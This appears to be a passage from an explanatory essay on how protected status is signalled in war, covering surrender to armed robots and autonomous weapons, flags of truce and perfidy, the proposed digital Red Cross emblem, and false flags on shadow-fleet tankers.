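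People were also nearby during another capture that winter, which the commander of a robot platoon described in 24 Kanal's interview *Кричали так, что было слышно далеко* ("They shouted so loudly it could be heard far away", 2026). After Russian soldiers fatally wounded a Ukrainian scout, aerial drones and a robot with a machine gun fired on them for five to seven minutes, until the Russians shouted that they wanted to surrender. A scouting party was close enough to communicate with them, and the Ukrainians took four or five prisoners.

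The largest claim comes from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Donbas in autumn 2026. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that Ukraine dropped armed robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. Kyiv says the operation led to more than 250 captures, which CNN could not verify. The video shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners, so it does not show that all of them surrendered to robots. Russia has also publicised a drone surrender. RIA Novosti's *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026) reported in June that a Russian drone had guided a trapped Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions.

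These accounts come mostly from the armies and companies involved, which have an interest in publicising successful captures but not missed surrenders. They suggest that a person can receive a surrender through a camera. They provide no evidence that a machine can recognise one by itself, because a human was probably watching or listening in every case with enough detail to judge. The soldiers also improvised signals, such as a message on cardboard, which is clear to someone who can read it but which software that looks only for raised hands might not recognise.

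### Sparrow on weapons that cannot recognise surrender

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) asks whether it is ethical to use such a weapon if it cannot reliably recognise surrender. Sparrow, a philosopher, saw no reason in principle why a machine could never recognise surrender reliably, but he expected this to remain difficult for decades.

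One difficulty is that a machine may not recognise surrender. It might find an armed soldier by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. It is harder to tell that the soldier has dropped the weapon, left cover and put up his hands. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, so this part of the argument is weaker than it was.

Sparrow's point about intention has held up better. Surrender gestures vary between countries and kinds of unit, so the receiver has to work out what the person means by them. According to Sparrow, a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and submit, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that missing it would be unreasonable. A weapon must also allow for false surrenders, or soldiers could stop it from attacking by raising their hands whenever it appeared.

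A weapon that cannot take prisoners creates a further problem even when everyone is honest. If soldiers surrender to a machine and nobody comes to collect them, Sparrow thinks they may rejoin the war after a reasonable time. But if both sides know this, each may come to suspect that any surrender to a machine is a trick, which would make it harder for honest soldiers to surrender.

How reliable would a machine have to be? Sparrow offers three possible standards:

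- It recognises surrender as often as human soldiers actually do in the field.
- It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check.
- It is nearly perfect.

Someone who cares only about reducing deaths should accept the lowest standard, since replacing soldiers with machines that exceed it would save lives. Someone who thinks each surrendering soldier has a right not to be attacked will want at least the standard of reasonable effort. That standard is also closest to Article 41, under which an attacker is judged by what he should have recognised. The lowest standard would allow machines the same rate of error that real soldiers reach through carelessness. Near-perfection is attractive because machines have no obvious upper limit on performance, but no army achieves it now, and demanding it could keep human soldiers in use even when they make more mistakes than the machines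 would.

Sparrow does not think every autonomous weapon has to meet one of these standards, because much depends on how long it operates alone. On what he calls a tight leash, the weapon selects among a few targets that are already under direct observation when a person launches it, and it strikes soon afterwards, so that person can check for surrender before launch. Sparrow compares this to a torpedo, which can take up to 40 minutes to reach a distant ship. If the crew surrenders while the torpedo is on its way, their deaths are a tragedy but not a war crime. On a long leash, the weapon searches a wide area for hours or months and may attack people who were not there when it set out, so nobody has checked whether they have surrendered.

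Sparrow is undecided about releasing a weapon that may strike months later, whether or not its target has surrendered. A commander might accept responsibility if the risk of hitting a surrendered target were low enough, but Sparrow still has the intuition that releasing such a weapon is wrong. The law on mines does not settle the question. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but anti-tank mines remain lawful even though they cannot recognise surrender either.

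Sparrow also considers requiring a human to approve every attack. The weapon would then not need to recognise surrender, but it would be useless when communications failed, which is when armies most want autonomy. He thinks the most promising approach is to limit autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to detect. In air-to-air combat, for example, there is no widely agreed way to surrender. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle, and a machine could plausibly learn to recognise these signs.

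Another option is an electronic surrender beacon, which would broadcast an agreed signal on an agreed frequency. It might work for ships and tanks, but few militias could afford one for every fighter. It also would not help much if raised hands still counted as surrender, because the weapon would still have to recognise them. Making the beacon the only valid way to surrender to a machine would avoid that problem, but a soldier with a broken beacon could then not surrender to it.

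### The ICRC and Wood

The ICRC's position is stricter than Sparrow's. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, reissued 2026) recommends a treaty ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. In the ICRC's view, each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must ensure at that moment that every strike it might carry out would be lawful. But the commander does not know whom the weapon will strike, or when or where. A soldier's status can change within seconds, and surrender has no single agreed form. Laying down a rifle and lifting one to shoot may look much the same to a sensor. The ICRC adds that using such weapons in swarms could amount to denying quarter if they cannot recognise people who are hors de combat.

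Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics of autonomous weapons have misunderstood distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at lawful targets. Part of his argument is that Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the enemy does not have to guess what the soldier is thinking. Dropping a weapon and raising one's hands form a visible pattern, and Wood reports that some autonomous platforms can already recognise such patterns.

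Wood's other main argument is that distinction governs attacks and not weapons as such. A bomb cannot recognise anyone, yet commanders may use it lawfully. The law also judges soldiers on the information reasonably available to them, a principle known as the Rendulic Rule after a case from the war crimes trials that followed the Second World War. It may require an infantryman in a trench to notice that a man is helpless, but not require the same of a fighter pilot passing overhead. Wood argues that what the law requires should likewise depend on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting, and that a poor system may be unlawful for one mission and acceptable for another.

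Wood illustrates the point with an enemy headquarters in a city. A bomb would kill everyone inside, including five to ten civilians. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers but would also mistake three to five civilians for armed men, perhaps because they were holding brooms. Wood argues that if the target's military value justifies the bomb, the commander must use the drone instead, because it will kill fewer civilians.

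Wood's first argument is a good answer to the ICRC's claim that only humans can reliably assess the context of a gesture. That claim, for which the ICRC cites Sparrow's 2015 article, is partly a prediction about technology. But the law requires people to express their intention to surrender clearly, not in a standard form, and the cardboard sign near Kharkiv was clear. A machine that recognises only the gestures in military manuals would sometimes attack people whom a soldier would have spared.

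The Rendulic Rule helps Wood less. It excuses a commander for not knowing what he could not reasonably find out, but it is much less clear that it excuses ignorance he created by sending a machine with poor sensors when he could have sent one with a camera and an operator. The headquarters example does not settle this either, because the drone there attacks only one building, which the commander has already studied, and the alternative is a bomb that would spare nobody.

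Wood and the ICRC both hold the human commander responsible for judging, before activation, what the weapon is likely to do. Wood concedes that a system without limits on time and area could pose grave risks, and the ICRC accepts autonomous weapons against objects such as tanks if states restrict their use. They disagree about whether a commander can ever judge the weapon's likely effects responsibly when the targets are people. Wood's answer is more convincing for a short attack on a place the commander has just observed. As the area and the time grow, the commander's knowledge goes out of date and the ICRC's argument gets stronger. A ban on all anti-personnel systems would therefore forbid some defensible uses, though it would be much easier to enforce than a rule that depended on how long each weapon had been flying.

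### Soldiers who may already be in a machine's power

In an earlier article, Wood argued that the law may protect some soldiers who have not tried to surrender. Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, start from the first route in Article 41, being in the enemy's power. They imagine tanks in the desert that meet a platoon of Iraqi infantry with rifles and no radio. The rifles cannot harm the tanks, and no other troops or civilians are nearby. The Iraqis have not surrendered, but the paper argues that they are hors de combat because they can do nothing to affect the fight. If infantry are travelling with the tanks, the Iraqis can shoot them and so remain lawful targets. The same reasoning applies to an autonomous drone that passes over enemy troops who cannot hurt it or anyone else. As machines become harder to damage, more of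 the soldiers who face them would be hors de combat.

Protection would then depend on the balance of power between the two sides, and nobody would need to signal anything. But if the tank crew told the soldiers to throw down their rifles, the soldiers would still have to comply or become targets again.

This interpretation is hard to reconcile with how states fight. Armies attack retreating and hopelessly outgunned troops, and the law does not generally require them to offer surrender first. The Iraqis might also face weaker opponents the next day. Umbrello and Wood concede that they have no direct response to a similar objection, that an enemy may lawfully bomb a distant supply train even though nobody aboard can fight back. They add that the Iraqis do not necessarily count as hors de combat. Their argument is more persuasive when the machine has effectively trapped someone, for example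 when an armed robot covers the only exit from a dugout and the men inside have nothing that could damage it. The operator may then have enough control to demand surrender, and has less military reason to fire without doing so.

### A clear signal and a receiver that cannot read it

Suppose a soldier lays down his rifle and walks into the open in daylight with his hands up. Any human enemy would understand that he is surrendering. The machine above him selects its own targets and does not recognise the gesture, so it fires. He is killed or injured whatever the law provides, and the legal question is whether the attacker did anything wrong.

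Whether an army breaches Article 41 when its weapon fails to recognise a surrender depends on what the article means by "the circumstances" in which an attacker should recognise that someone is hors de combat. If they include the machine's limitations, nobody should have recognised the surrender and there may be no breach. Armies would then have an incentive to use weapons with worse sensors, because they would have less of a duty to recognise surrender. Buchan's standard of the reasonable combatant points towards the opposite answer. If a commander may have to use binoculars that are within reach, he should not be able to avoid the duty by sending a weapon that cannot detect surrender. An army could compare such a weapon to artillery, whose crews often cannot see their targets either, but a shell lands shortly after firing, at a place the crew has chosen, whereas a roaming weapon may encounter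 people nobody had considered.

Even if the attack was unlawful, a criminal conviction would be unlikely, because the grave breach requires knowledge that the person was hors de combat. A commander who released the weapon hours earlier did not know that this soldier would surrender. Sparrow points out that if releasing a weapon counts as attacking everyone it might strike, the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered grows with the number of possible targets. The ICRC's view that the attack begins at activation has a similar consequence. Wood also traces the machine's actions back to the person who deployed it, and none of the three treats the machine as the responsible party.

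The attacker should bear the legal loss, because he can do the most to prevent it. He knows what the sensors can detect, and he can shorten the mission or keep an operator watching. The soldier on the ground does not know what kind of machine he is facing. A compulsory beacon would shift the burden to the soldier, who could be killed if its battery died.

A human operator does not remove the problem completely. RAND notes that enemy jamming, bad weather or difficult terrain can cut the link to a robot, and a soldier with his hands up may not be able to tell that nobody is watching any more. The up-and-down movement in the Ukrainian scheme at least shows him that the operator has seen him. Without such an acknowledgement, he has to guess whether to stand still, try another gesture or run for cover, and the enemy may treat running as an attempt to escape.

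## Flags of truce, protective emblems and the ban on false signals

A flag of truce lets enemies talk without either side surrendering, for example to arrange a prisoner exchange or the collection of the wounded. The envoy has to walk towards enemy soldiers, and his safety depends on their believing that he has come to talk.

### The envoy's protection

The Hague Regulations, annexed to the convention that the United States published as *Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), deal with envoys in Articles 32 to 34. Under Article 32, an envoy is inviolable if one side has authorised him to communicate with the other and he advances under a white flag. The enemy may then neither attack him nor take him prisoner. The same protection covers the trumpeter, bugler or drummer, the flag-bearer and the interpreter who may come with him.

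The white flag comes close to creating an envoy's protected status. An officer with written authority to negotiate but no flag looks like any other soldier crossing open ground, and the enemy may treat him as one. The envoy also needs authority, since a soldier who carries the flag on his own initiative cannot speak for his side. But the enemy cannot check that authority from 200 metres away, so it has to hold its fire and check his papers when he arrives.

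Under Article 33, a commander does not always have to receive an envoy. He may be about to attack, or may suspect that the envoy mainly wants to inspect his guns. He may take necessary steps to stop the envoy from gathering information, and may detain him temporarily if he abuses his mission. Under Article 34, the envoy loses his inviolability only if there is clear and incontestable proof that he used his position to provoke or commit an act of treachery. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* records a broader customary rule, under which an envoy loses inviolability if he exploits his position to commit any act contrary to international law and harmful to the enemy. The Hague text's high standard of proof makes sense because a nervous commander could otherwise nearly always find a reason to shoot the envoy.

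Soldiers use a white flag to signal either a request to talk or an offer to surrender. In December 1944, four Germans carried one to the American lines around the besieged Belgian town of Bastogne to demand that the Americans surrender. The Americans blindfolded the officers and passed their message to headquarters. They sent the officers back with General Anthony McAuliffe's reply, "Nuts!", and the siege continued.

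The Americans were legally free to turn the envoys away, although they could not have refused a genuine surrender. The flag protected only the envoys. The German troops behind them remained lawful targets, because a flag of truce does not suspend the fighting unless both sides agree to a ceasefire. Afterwards the envoys returned to their own side instead of becoming prisoners.

### The unmarked hospital

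The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and things that the law protects for their role in caring for the wounded or in certain humanitarian work. The cross dates from the 1860s and reverses the colours of the Swiss flag. D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, explain that it also had to be simple enough to reproduce quickly in wartime. States added the crystal in 2005.

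Military medical services and chaplains may display these emblems, and so may the ICRC and the international federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. Civilian hospitals and ambulances need permission from a competent authority, usually the state.

In *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems*, Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues (2022) imagine two pilots flying towards a hospital that their planners have told them is a military warehouse. Just before they release their bombs, one pilot notices a large red cross on the roof and calls off the attack.

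Without the cross, the pilots would probably have bombed the building, but the hospital would have had the same right to be spared, just as an army doctor keeps his protection without an armband. The planners would still have had to do everything feasible to check the target. The missing cross would matter mainly in assigning blame, since a pilot who honestly believed she was bombing a warehouse did not intend to attack a hospital.

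The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally attack a hospital, whether or not the hospital displays an emblem. A separate offence covers intentional attacks on buildings, vehicles and staff that use protective emblems lawfully. A prosecutor can prove intent more easily if the hospital had a ten-metre cross on its roof.

An army cannot make an ammunition store immune by painting a red cross on it, and an enemy who learns what is inside may attack it. A real hospital can also lose its protection while still displaying the cross, for instance if soldiers fire from it and ignore a warning to stop.

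A signal of protected status is useful only if it reaches the person who is about to shoot. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The organisation had given the hospital's coordinates to the American military, but they had not reached the gunship's crew. American investigators concluded that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized.

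### Perfidy, ruses and improper use

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. The offence has four elements:

1. A person does something that invites an enemy's trust.
2. The trust concerns protection under the law of armed conflict. The enemy comes to believe that he must protect someone, or that he is himself entitled to protection.
3. The person intends to betray that trust.
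4. An enemy dies, suffers injury or falls into captivity as a result.

The article's examples are pretending to negotiate under a flag of truce, to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian, and falsely claiming protection by using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state.

Ruses of war are lawful, and Article 37 lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A ruse can kill as many people as perfidy does. Inflatable tanks may lure an enemy column into an ambush, but they don't make its commander hold back in the belief that the law requires it. A soldier may deceive the enemy about his position, strength and intended target, but he may not kill by deceiving the enemy about who is protected.

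Enemy uniforms fit awkwardly into this scheme. A German who dresses as an American invites Americans to trust him as a comrade, and the law of armed conflict does not protect soldiers from their own side. On the usual view this is therefore not perfidy, though other rules restrict it. In 1947 an American military court acquitted Otto Skorzeny, who had sent German commandos behind American lines in American uniforms during the Ardennes offensive. The older rule banned "improper use" of enemy uniforms, and lawyers disagreed about whether that covered wearing them without fighting in them. Article 39 of the Protocol is stricter, and forbids them during attacks and also to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. (The law of naval warfare is more lenient about false flags, as long as a warship shows its true one before it opens fire.)

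Misusing a protective sign is unlawful even if nobody gets hurt. Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross and its equivalents, and deliberate misuse of the flag of truce. Henckaerts lists both bans as customary rules that also apply in civil wars. In July 2008, Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers tricked guerrillas into handing over 15 hostages, including the politician Ingrid Betancourt. The soldiers captured two guerrillas and killed nobody. President Álvaro Uribe later admitted that one of the team had worn a red cross, and he apologised to the ICRC. The misuse gave Colombian guerrillas a reason to distrust real Red Cross delegates, even though most people would call the rescue a good deed.

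| Act | Classification |
|---|---|
| Setting out inflatable tanks to draw enemy fire | Lawful ruse |
| Playing dead to avoid being shot, then crawling home | Lawful, since there is no betrayal that harms an enemy |
| Raising a white flag, then killing the soldier who comes forward to talk | Perfidy and misuse of the flag |
| Doing the same, but missing | Misuse of the flag; Article 37 requires a result |
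| Carrying ammunition in an ambulance marked with a red cross | Improper use of the emblem |
| Attacking in the enemy's uniform | Breach of Article 39, usually not perfidy |

### How few false flags it takes

A calculation shows why the law treats false signals so seriously. Suppose 100 parties face an enemy commander. Twenty want to talk and always raise a white flag. The other 80 want to fight, and a share *q* of them raise a white flag as a trick. The commander sees 20 + 80*q* white flags and cannot tell which 20 are genuine.

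Suppose also that holding fire is sensible only if at least 90% of flags are genuine. That would be right for a commander who thinks that falling for a trick is nine times as bad as honouring a genuine flag is good. The condition is

20 / (20 + 80*q*) ≥ 0.9

which gives *q* ≤ 1/36, or about 2.8%. Of the 80 parties who want to fight, two can cheat before the flag stops working. A third makes it unsafe.

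| Parties that fake the flag | Share of the 80 | Genuine share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 3.75% | 87.0% |
| 8 | 10% | 71.4% |
| 20 | 25% | 50% |
| 80 | 100% | 20% |

The limit is low because honest parties are a minority. If half of the 100 wanted to talk, about 11% of the rest could cheat. If only five wanted to talk, the limit would fall to about 0.6%, so less cheating is enough to make the flag unreliable when few people want to talk.

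The party that cheats gets all the benefit of the surprise, while the 20 honest parties suffer most of the harm. Each cheat can also reason that one more false flag will hardly change the average. The law therefore has to deter at least 78 of the 80, and fear of a trial after the war is unlikely to be enough by itself. Armies also have a reason to punish cheats themselves, because they may soon need the enemy to honour a white flag.

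The commander can also reduce the harm from a trick by staying behind cover and making the envoy come forward alone. If the possible loss falls until it equals the possible gain, he can hold fire when only half the flags are genuine, and *q* can rise to 25%. He could also check flags before relying on them. If he exposed nine out of ten fakes and never rejected a genuine flag, he could keep his 90% standard until about 28% of the 80 were cheating.

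The law requires more than this calculation of what is sensible. A commander may not shoot a genuine envoy just because other people's flags have been false. But soldiers who have seen friends killed by an enemy using a false flag of truce will be slower to hold their fire, even when the Hague Regulations require it.

A false flag does this damage even when the attack fails, but Article 37 applies only if the trick kills, injures or captures someone. In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, Corn argues that the law should also punish the attempt. He thinks the threat of losing combatant immunity does too little to make fighters distinguish themselves from civilians, especially in civil wars, where rebels have no such immunity. The ban on perfidy is supposed to add a further deterrent, but it doesn't cover failed attempts by fighters posing as civilians.

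Corn is right about where the harm lies. The gap is narrower for flags and emblems, because Article 38 already bans their misuse whatever the result. His proposal would therefore matter most where a fighter pretends to be a civilian or to be wounded without using any sign. Intent is also hardest to prove in those cases, since a man in plain clothes with a pistol under his coat may be planning an ambush or deserting.

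### A red cross for computers

A hacker who breaks into a hospital's network does not see the cross on its roof. In 2020 the ICRC began leading research on a digital emblem, a machine-readable mark that would identify computer systems protected by the law of armed conflict. At the beginning of 2022, while that research was under way, the ICRC discovered that hackers had reached servers holding personal data on more than half a million people, including detainees and unaccompanied children.

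Rodenhäuser and colleagues want a digital emblem to cover devices, online services, stored data and communications, such as those between an ambulance and a hospital. *Digital Emblems*, a draft list of technical requirements by Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), limits it to digital services used only for protected purposes. Under that limit, a server that held both patient records and an army's supply orders would not qualify, and a hospital could not mark the power station it depends on.

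Like the painted cross, the digital emblem would signal a protection that already exists. Governments disagree about whether data count as an "object" that the law protects from attack, and about whether disabling a computer without physically damaging it is an "attack" at all. D'Cunha and Vignati argue that these disputes hardly affect hospitals, because warring parties must respect and protect medical services in any case. Deleting or encrypting patient records already breaks that duty.

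The emblem would be most useful against mistakes. In another hypothetical case from Rodenhäuser and colleagues, a military cyber unit is developing malware that spreads on its own through the enemy's logistics software. The unit finds digital emblems on some of the systems that run the software, investigates, and learns that they belong to a hospital. Its programmers can then make the malware spare marked systems. A program would then receive the signal, and no human would be looking at the target when the malware arrived.

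### Why attackers must be able to check in secret

Linker, a researcher at ETH Zurich, is the lead designer of the prototype, ADEM (Authentic Digital Emblem). In *The Digital Emblem*, Linker (2026) describes attackers as the system's most important users, whereas most security systems serve the people the owner wants to let in.

Before disabling a server, a military unit has to be able to check it for a digital emblem without the owner noticing, just as a pilot can look at a hospital roof without alerting anyone inside. If the owner could detect the check, he would know that an attack might be coming, so the unit would have a strong reason not to check. Owners of ordinary military servers could even publish emblem information just to see who looked at it, which is why Fainchtein and colleagues warn that detectable checks would turn the emblem into an intrusion alarm.

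The first standard is meant to use the domain name system, the internet's directory. Computers constantly look up addresses there, so a checker might go unnoticed among the many other users. This may not always work, so the requirements include that each design specify who could notice a check and under what conditions.

Letting attackers check for the emblem secretly makes it harder to convict those who ignore it. An investigator might be able to prove that the emblem was available to anyone who looked for it, but would need a record of the check to prove that the attacker did look. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that giving the hospital such a record would defeat the secrecy. The attacker could keep one, but a unit that saw the emblem and attacked anyway is unlikely to hand it over. Secrecy is probably still the right choice, because it persuades law-abiding attackers to check, and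 an emblem that nobody dares to check would not save any hospital.

### How a digital emblem proves that it is genuine

Anyone can paint a red cross, and anyone could copy a line of text that claims protection. ADEM uses digital signatures instead. An organisation has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, with which others can verify that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out a procedure that works roughly as follows:

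1. The hospital writes a statement listing the internet addresses that are protected and the dates on which the statement starts and expires.
2. It signs the statement with its private key.
3. An authority, such as a government, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. It can also restrict the hospital to certain addresses or limit how long each emblem lasts.
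4. The attacker checks the signatures, dates and restrictions, and decides whether he trusts the authority.

The hospital must also record its main public key in the public logs that already track website certificates. It then cannot deny having used the key, and must commit to a consistent set of keys. In case someone steals a key, the system must either have a way to revoke it or use credentials that expire quickly.

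The check produces a graded result, from an unsigned emblem at the lowest level to one endorsed by an authority that the attacker trusts at the highest. A military unit might trust only its own government and its allies, so a hospital on the other side would benefit from endorsements by several authorities. The ICRC does not want a central issuer. D'Cunha and Vignati argue that, as with the painted emblem, the authority responsible for each user should decide when and where to display it. This keeps any single body from controlling the emblem, but attackers must then judge many authorities.

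A signature proves who made a claim but not that the claim is true, and the same limit applies to signed credentials for AI agents. In terms of the white-flag calculation, signatures would catch outsiders who forge emblems but not an authorised insider who abuses one. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) describes how a dishonest state could copy a simple file emblem onto other devices, or route its own operations through a device that has a genuine one. ADEM makes copying less useful because the signed statement names the protected addresses, but it does not stop an army from sending its attacks through a real hospital's server. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* proposes replacing the fixed emblem with a freshly generated proof.

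### The state of the project in 2026

No treaty recognises a digital emblem yet. *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024), a resolution adopted by consensus at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, only encourages the ICRC to keep studying the emblem's purpose, feasibility and legal basis. According to Linker, the prototype had its first test with NATO in a military exercise in 2025.

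Technical work is under way at both the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's standards, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The IETF's working group on digital emblems started in July 2025. Its charter, IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, requires three documents in strict order: the requirements, a general architecture, and a protocol for finding and checking emblems through the domain name system. The group had planned a last call for comments on the requirements in November 2025. In July 2026 the requirements document was still a draft and, according to the IETF document list, the only draft the group had adopted. The ADEM specification was an individual submission.

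On 9 July 2026 the ICRC opened the second phase of the project in Geneva, which is supposed to turn the idea into something organisations can use. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) names Switzerland, the ITU, Microsoft, the Saudi government and the British and Australian Red Cross among the partners. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that engineers still have to test, standardise and validate the prototype. SRF's *Digitales Rotes Kreuz* raises the more basic open question of who will certify that an organisation is really humanitarian. In November the ICRC's envoy presented the project at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China.

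Once the standards exist, states would have to add the emblem to treaty law. They could adopt a new protocol, as they did for the red crystal, or amend the annex to Additional Protocol I on light, radio and electronic signals, as they last did in 1993. Until then, using a false digital emblem to kill could arguably still amount to perfidy, because Article 37 is not limited to recognised signs. The ban on improper use is harder to apply to an emblem that no treaty mentions.

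### Does marking a hospital help its attackers?

An emblem that helps careful attackers avoid a system also helps malicious ones find it. A criminal group that wants to extort money from hospitals could search for emblems to compile a list of targets.

Rodenhäuser and colleagues accept that this risk is real, but argue that skilled attackers can already identify a hospital's systems easily, so the added danger comes mostly from less skilled attackers who would not otherwise have found them. The ICRC and the Australian Red Cross consulted 44 experts from 16 countries, and a majority thought the likely benefits outweighed the risks. The experts were giving informed opinions about a system that did not yet exist, and they did not estimate how many attacks an emblem would prevent or attract.

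Experience with sharing physical locations is discouraging but inconclusive. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) cites Kunduz and a 2021 attack at al-Atareb in Syria as cases of armed forces striking medical facilities whose coordinates they had been able to obtain. If the American investigators were right, the Kunduz strike resulted from a failure to pass on the coordinates. Al-Atareb suggests that knowing a hospital's location does not restrain an attacker who is willing to hit it. Neither case shows that sharing the coordinates caused the attack.

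The other reply is that a hospital can take its emblem down. Under the July version of the requirements from Fainchtein and colleagues, nobody should be able to tell after removal that the emblem was ever there, so letting it expire is not enough. ADEM may not meet that standard, because its public key logs are permanent. The logs would not list a hospital's protected machines, but they could show that the hospital had once prepared to issue emblems.

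Even so, the option to stay unmarked is a good answer to the objection, and hospitals have it only because the emblem does not create the protection. A hospital that mainly fears criminals can stay unmarked and keep all its rights. A hospital that an army's self-spreading malware might reach has more to gain from an emblem, at least if that army tries to obey the law. If the law protected only marked systems, the first hospital would have to identify itself to criminals to get any special protection from armies.

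## Ship nationality and the loss of protection without a flag

Although a hospital that takes down its red cross keeps its legal protection, a merchant ship that loses its nationality loses its main protection on the high seas. Normally, only a ship's flag state may exercise jurisdiction over it there. Hundreds of ships now sail under false flags. Many belong to the "shadow fleet", the ageing, obscurely owned tankers that carry sanctioned oil, mainly for Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

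### How a ship gets its nationality

No state may claim sovereignty over the high seas, so the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) puts each ship there under the authority of one state to keep it from escaping the law. Article 91 (in the copy published by IMOA, a Philippine maritime institute) lets every state set its own conditions for granting nationality to ships. A state that gives a ship the right to fly its flag must issue documents proving it.

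Some states run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships on easy terms. The three largest, those of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, together account for over 40% of the world's shipping capacity, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from RUSI, a London defence institute.

Under Article 92, a ship sails under one flag only, and the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, except where treaties provide otherwise. A French frigate that suspects a Liberian tanker of breaking French sanctions therefore needs Liberia's permission to board it. If Liberia agrees, the tanker's owner cannot veto the boarding. When the United States stopped the tanker *Centuries* in December 2025, it had authorisation from Panama, the flag state (Jennifer Parker, Lowy Institute, 2026).

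In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to control its ships effectively. It must keep a register, have ships surveyed, make sure masters and officers are qualified, and hold inquiries into serious accidents. If another state has clear grounds to believe that the flag state is neglecting these duties, it may report the facts, and the flag state must investigate, but the article offers no further remedy.

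Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between ship and state but does not define it. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has given this requirement little force. McLaughlin (2026) explains in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding* that the tribunal held in the *Saiga (No. 2)* and *Virginia G* cases that lax supervision does not entitle other states to reject a ship's registration.

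### Flag, register, number and broadcast

An observer can identify a ship by several signs, and they do not always agree.

| Sign | What it is | Does it give the ship a nationality? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag flown | Cloth at the stern or paint on the hull | No | Anyone can hoist or paint one |
| Registration | An entry in a state's register, with documents to prove it | Normally yes | Forgers copy certificates and invent registries |
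| IMO number | A permanent number that stays with the ship when its name, owner or flag changes | No | Crews hide it, or use a scrapped ship's identity |
| AIS broadcast | A radio message from the Automatic Identification System giving identity, position and course | No | Crews switch it off or send false data |

A ship's legal status comes from a state's grant of nationality, which registration normally records. UNCLOS doesn't require states to register some small craft, so a small boat can have a nationality without being registered. The flag is only a sign of that nationality, so a stateless tanker can't become Liberian by flying Liberia's flag, or a Liberian one stateless because its flag has blown away. But a naval officer sees the flag and the AIS data first, and has to ask a government whether the ship is on its register.

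These signs diverged in the case of the tanker *Midag*. Tracking data listed it under the flag of Zimbabwe, according to *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker* (Cook, 2026). Landlocked states such as Zimbabwe may have ships, so the listing alone was not evidence of a false flag. EU forces boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean on 13 November 2026 and found that the flag was false.

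The permanent number, issued under a scheme of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, is the best way to track a ship through changes of name. However, it does not show which state is responsible for the ship, a gap that also matters for the registration of AI agents. It is also not secure. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Urges Member States to Crack Down on False-Flag Ships* (2026) reports that ships in the Strait of Hormuz have been concealing their numbers. Other ships have taken over the identities of scrapped ones, and The Maritime Executive's *Norwegian Shipowners Call on IMO to Address ID Theft of Scrapped Vessels* (2026) reports a complaint about this from Norway's shipowners.

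### The right of visit

Article 110 of UNCLOS lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship without the flag state's consent in a few situations. The procedure has four stages:

1. **Suspicion.** The warship needs reasonable ground to suspect piracy, slave trading, certain unauthorised broadcasting, a lack of nationality, or that the ship really has the warship's own nationality despite flying a foreign flag or refusing to show one. Breaking another country's sanctions is not on the list.
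2. **Documents.** The warship may send a boat under an officer's command to check the ship's right to fly its flag.
3. **Further examination.** If the documents leave the suspicion standing, the boarding party may examine the ship further, "with all possible consideration".
4. **Compensation.** If the suspicion proves unfounded, the ship must receive compensation for any loss or damage, provided that it did nothing to justify the suspicion.

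The last rule divides the cost of a mistaken boarding sensibly. A navy that boards an innocent ship pays the owner for the delay, but the owner would have a poor claim if the crew had painted over the ship's name.

On 1 December 2026 the EU's naval operation in the Indian Ocean used this power on the tanker *Soufia 1*, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026). Maritime authorities and commercial sources had given it grounds for suspicion. Spanish sailors boarded with the master's cooperation, examined and photographed the registration papers, and made further enquiries. They concluded that the ship had no valid flag. The tanker then continued its voyage with 24 crew and no cargo.

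### What may follow a boarding

The *Soufia 1* could sail on because the right of visit is a power to check a ship's nationality. UNCLOS does not specify what a navy may do after confirming that a ship has none.

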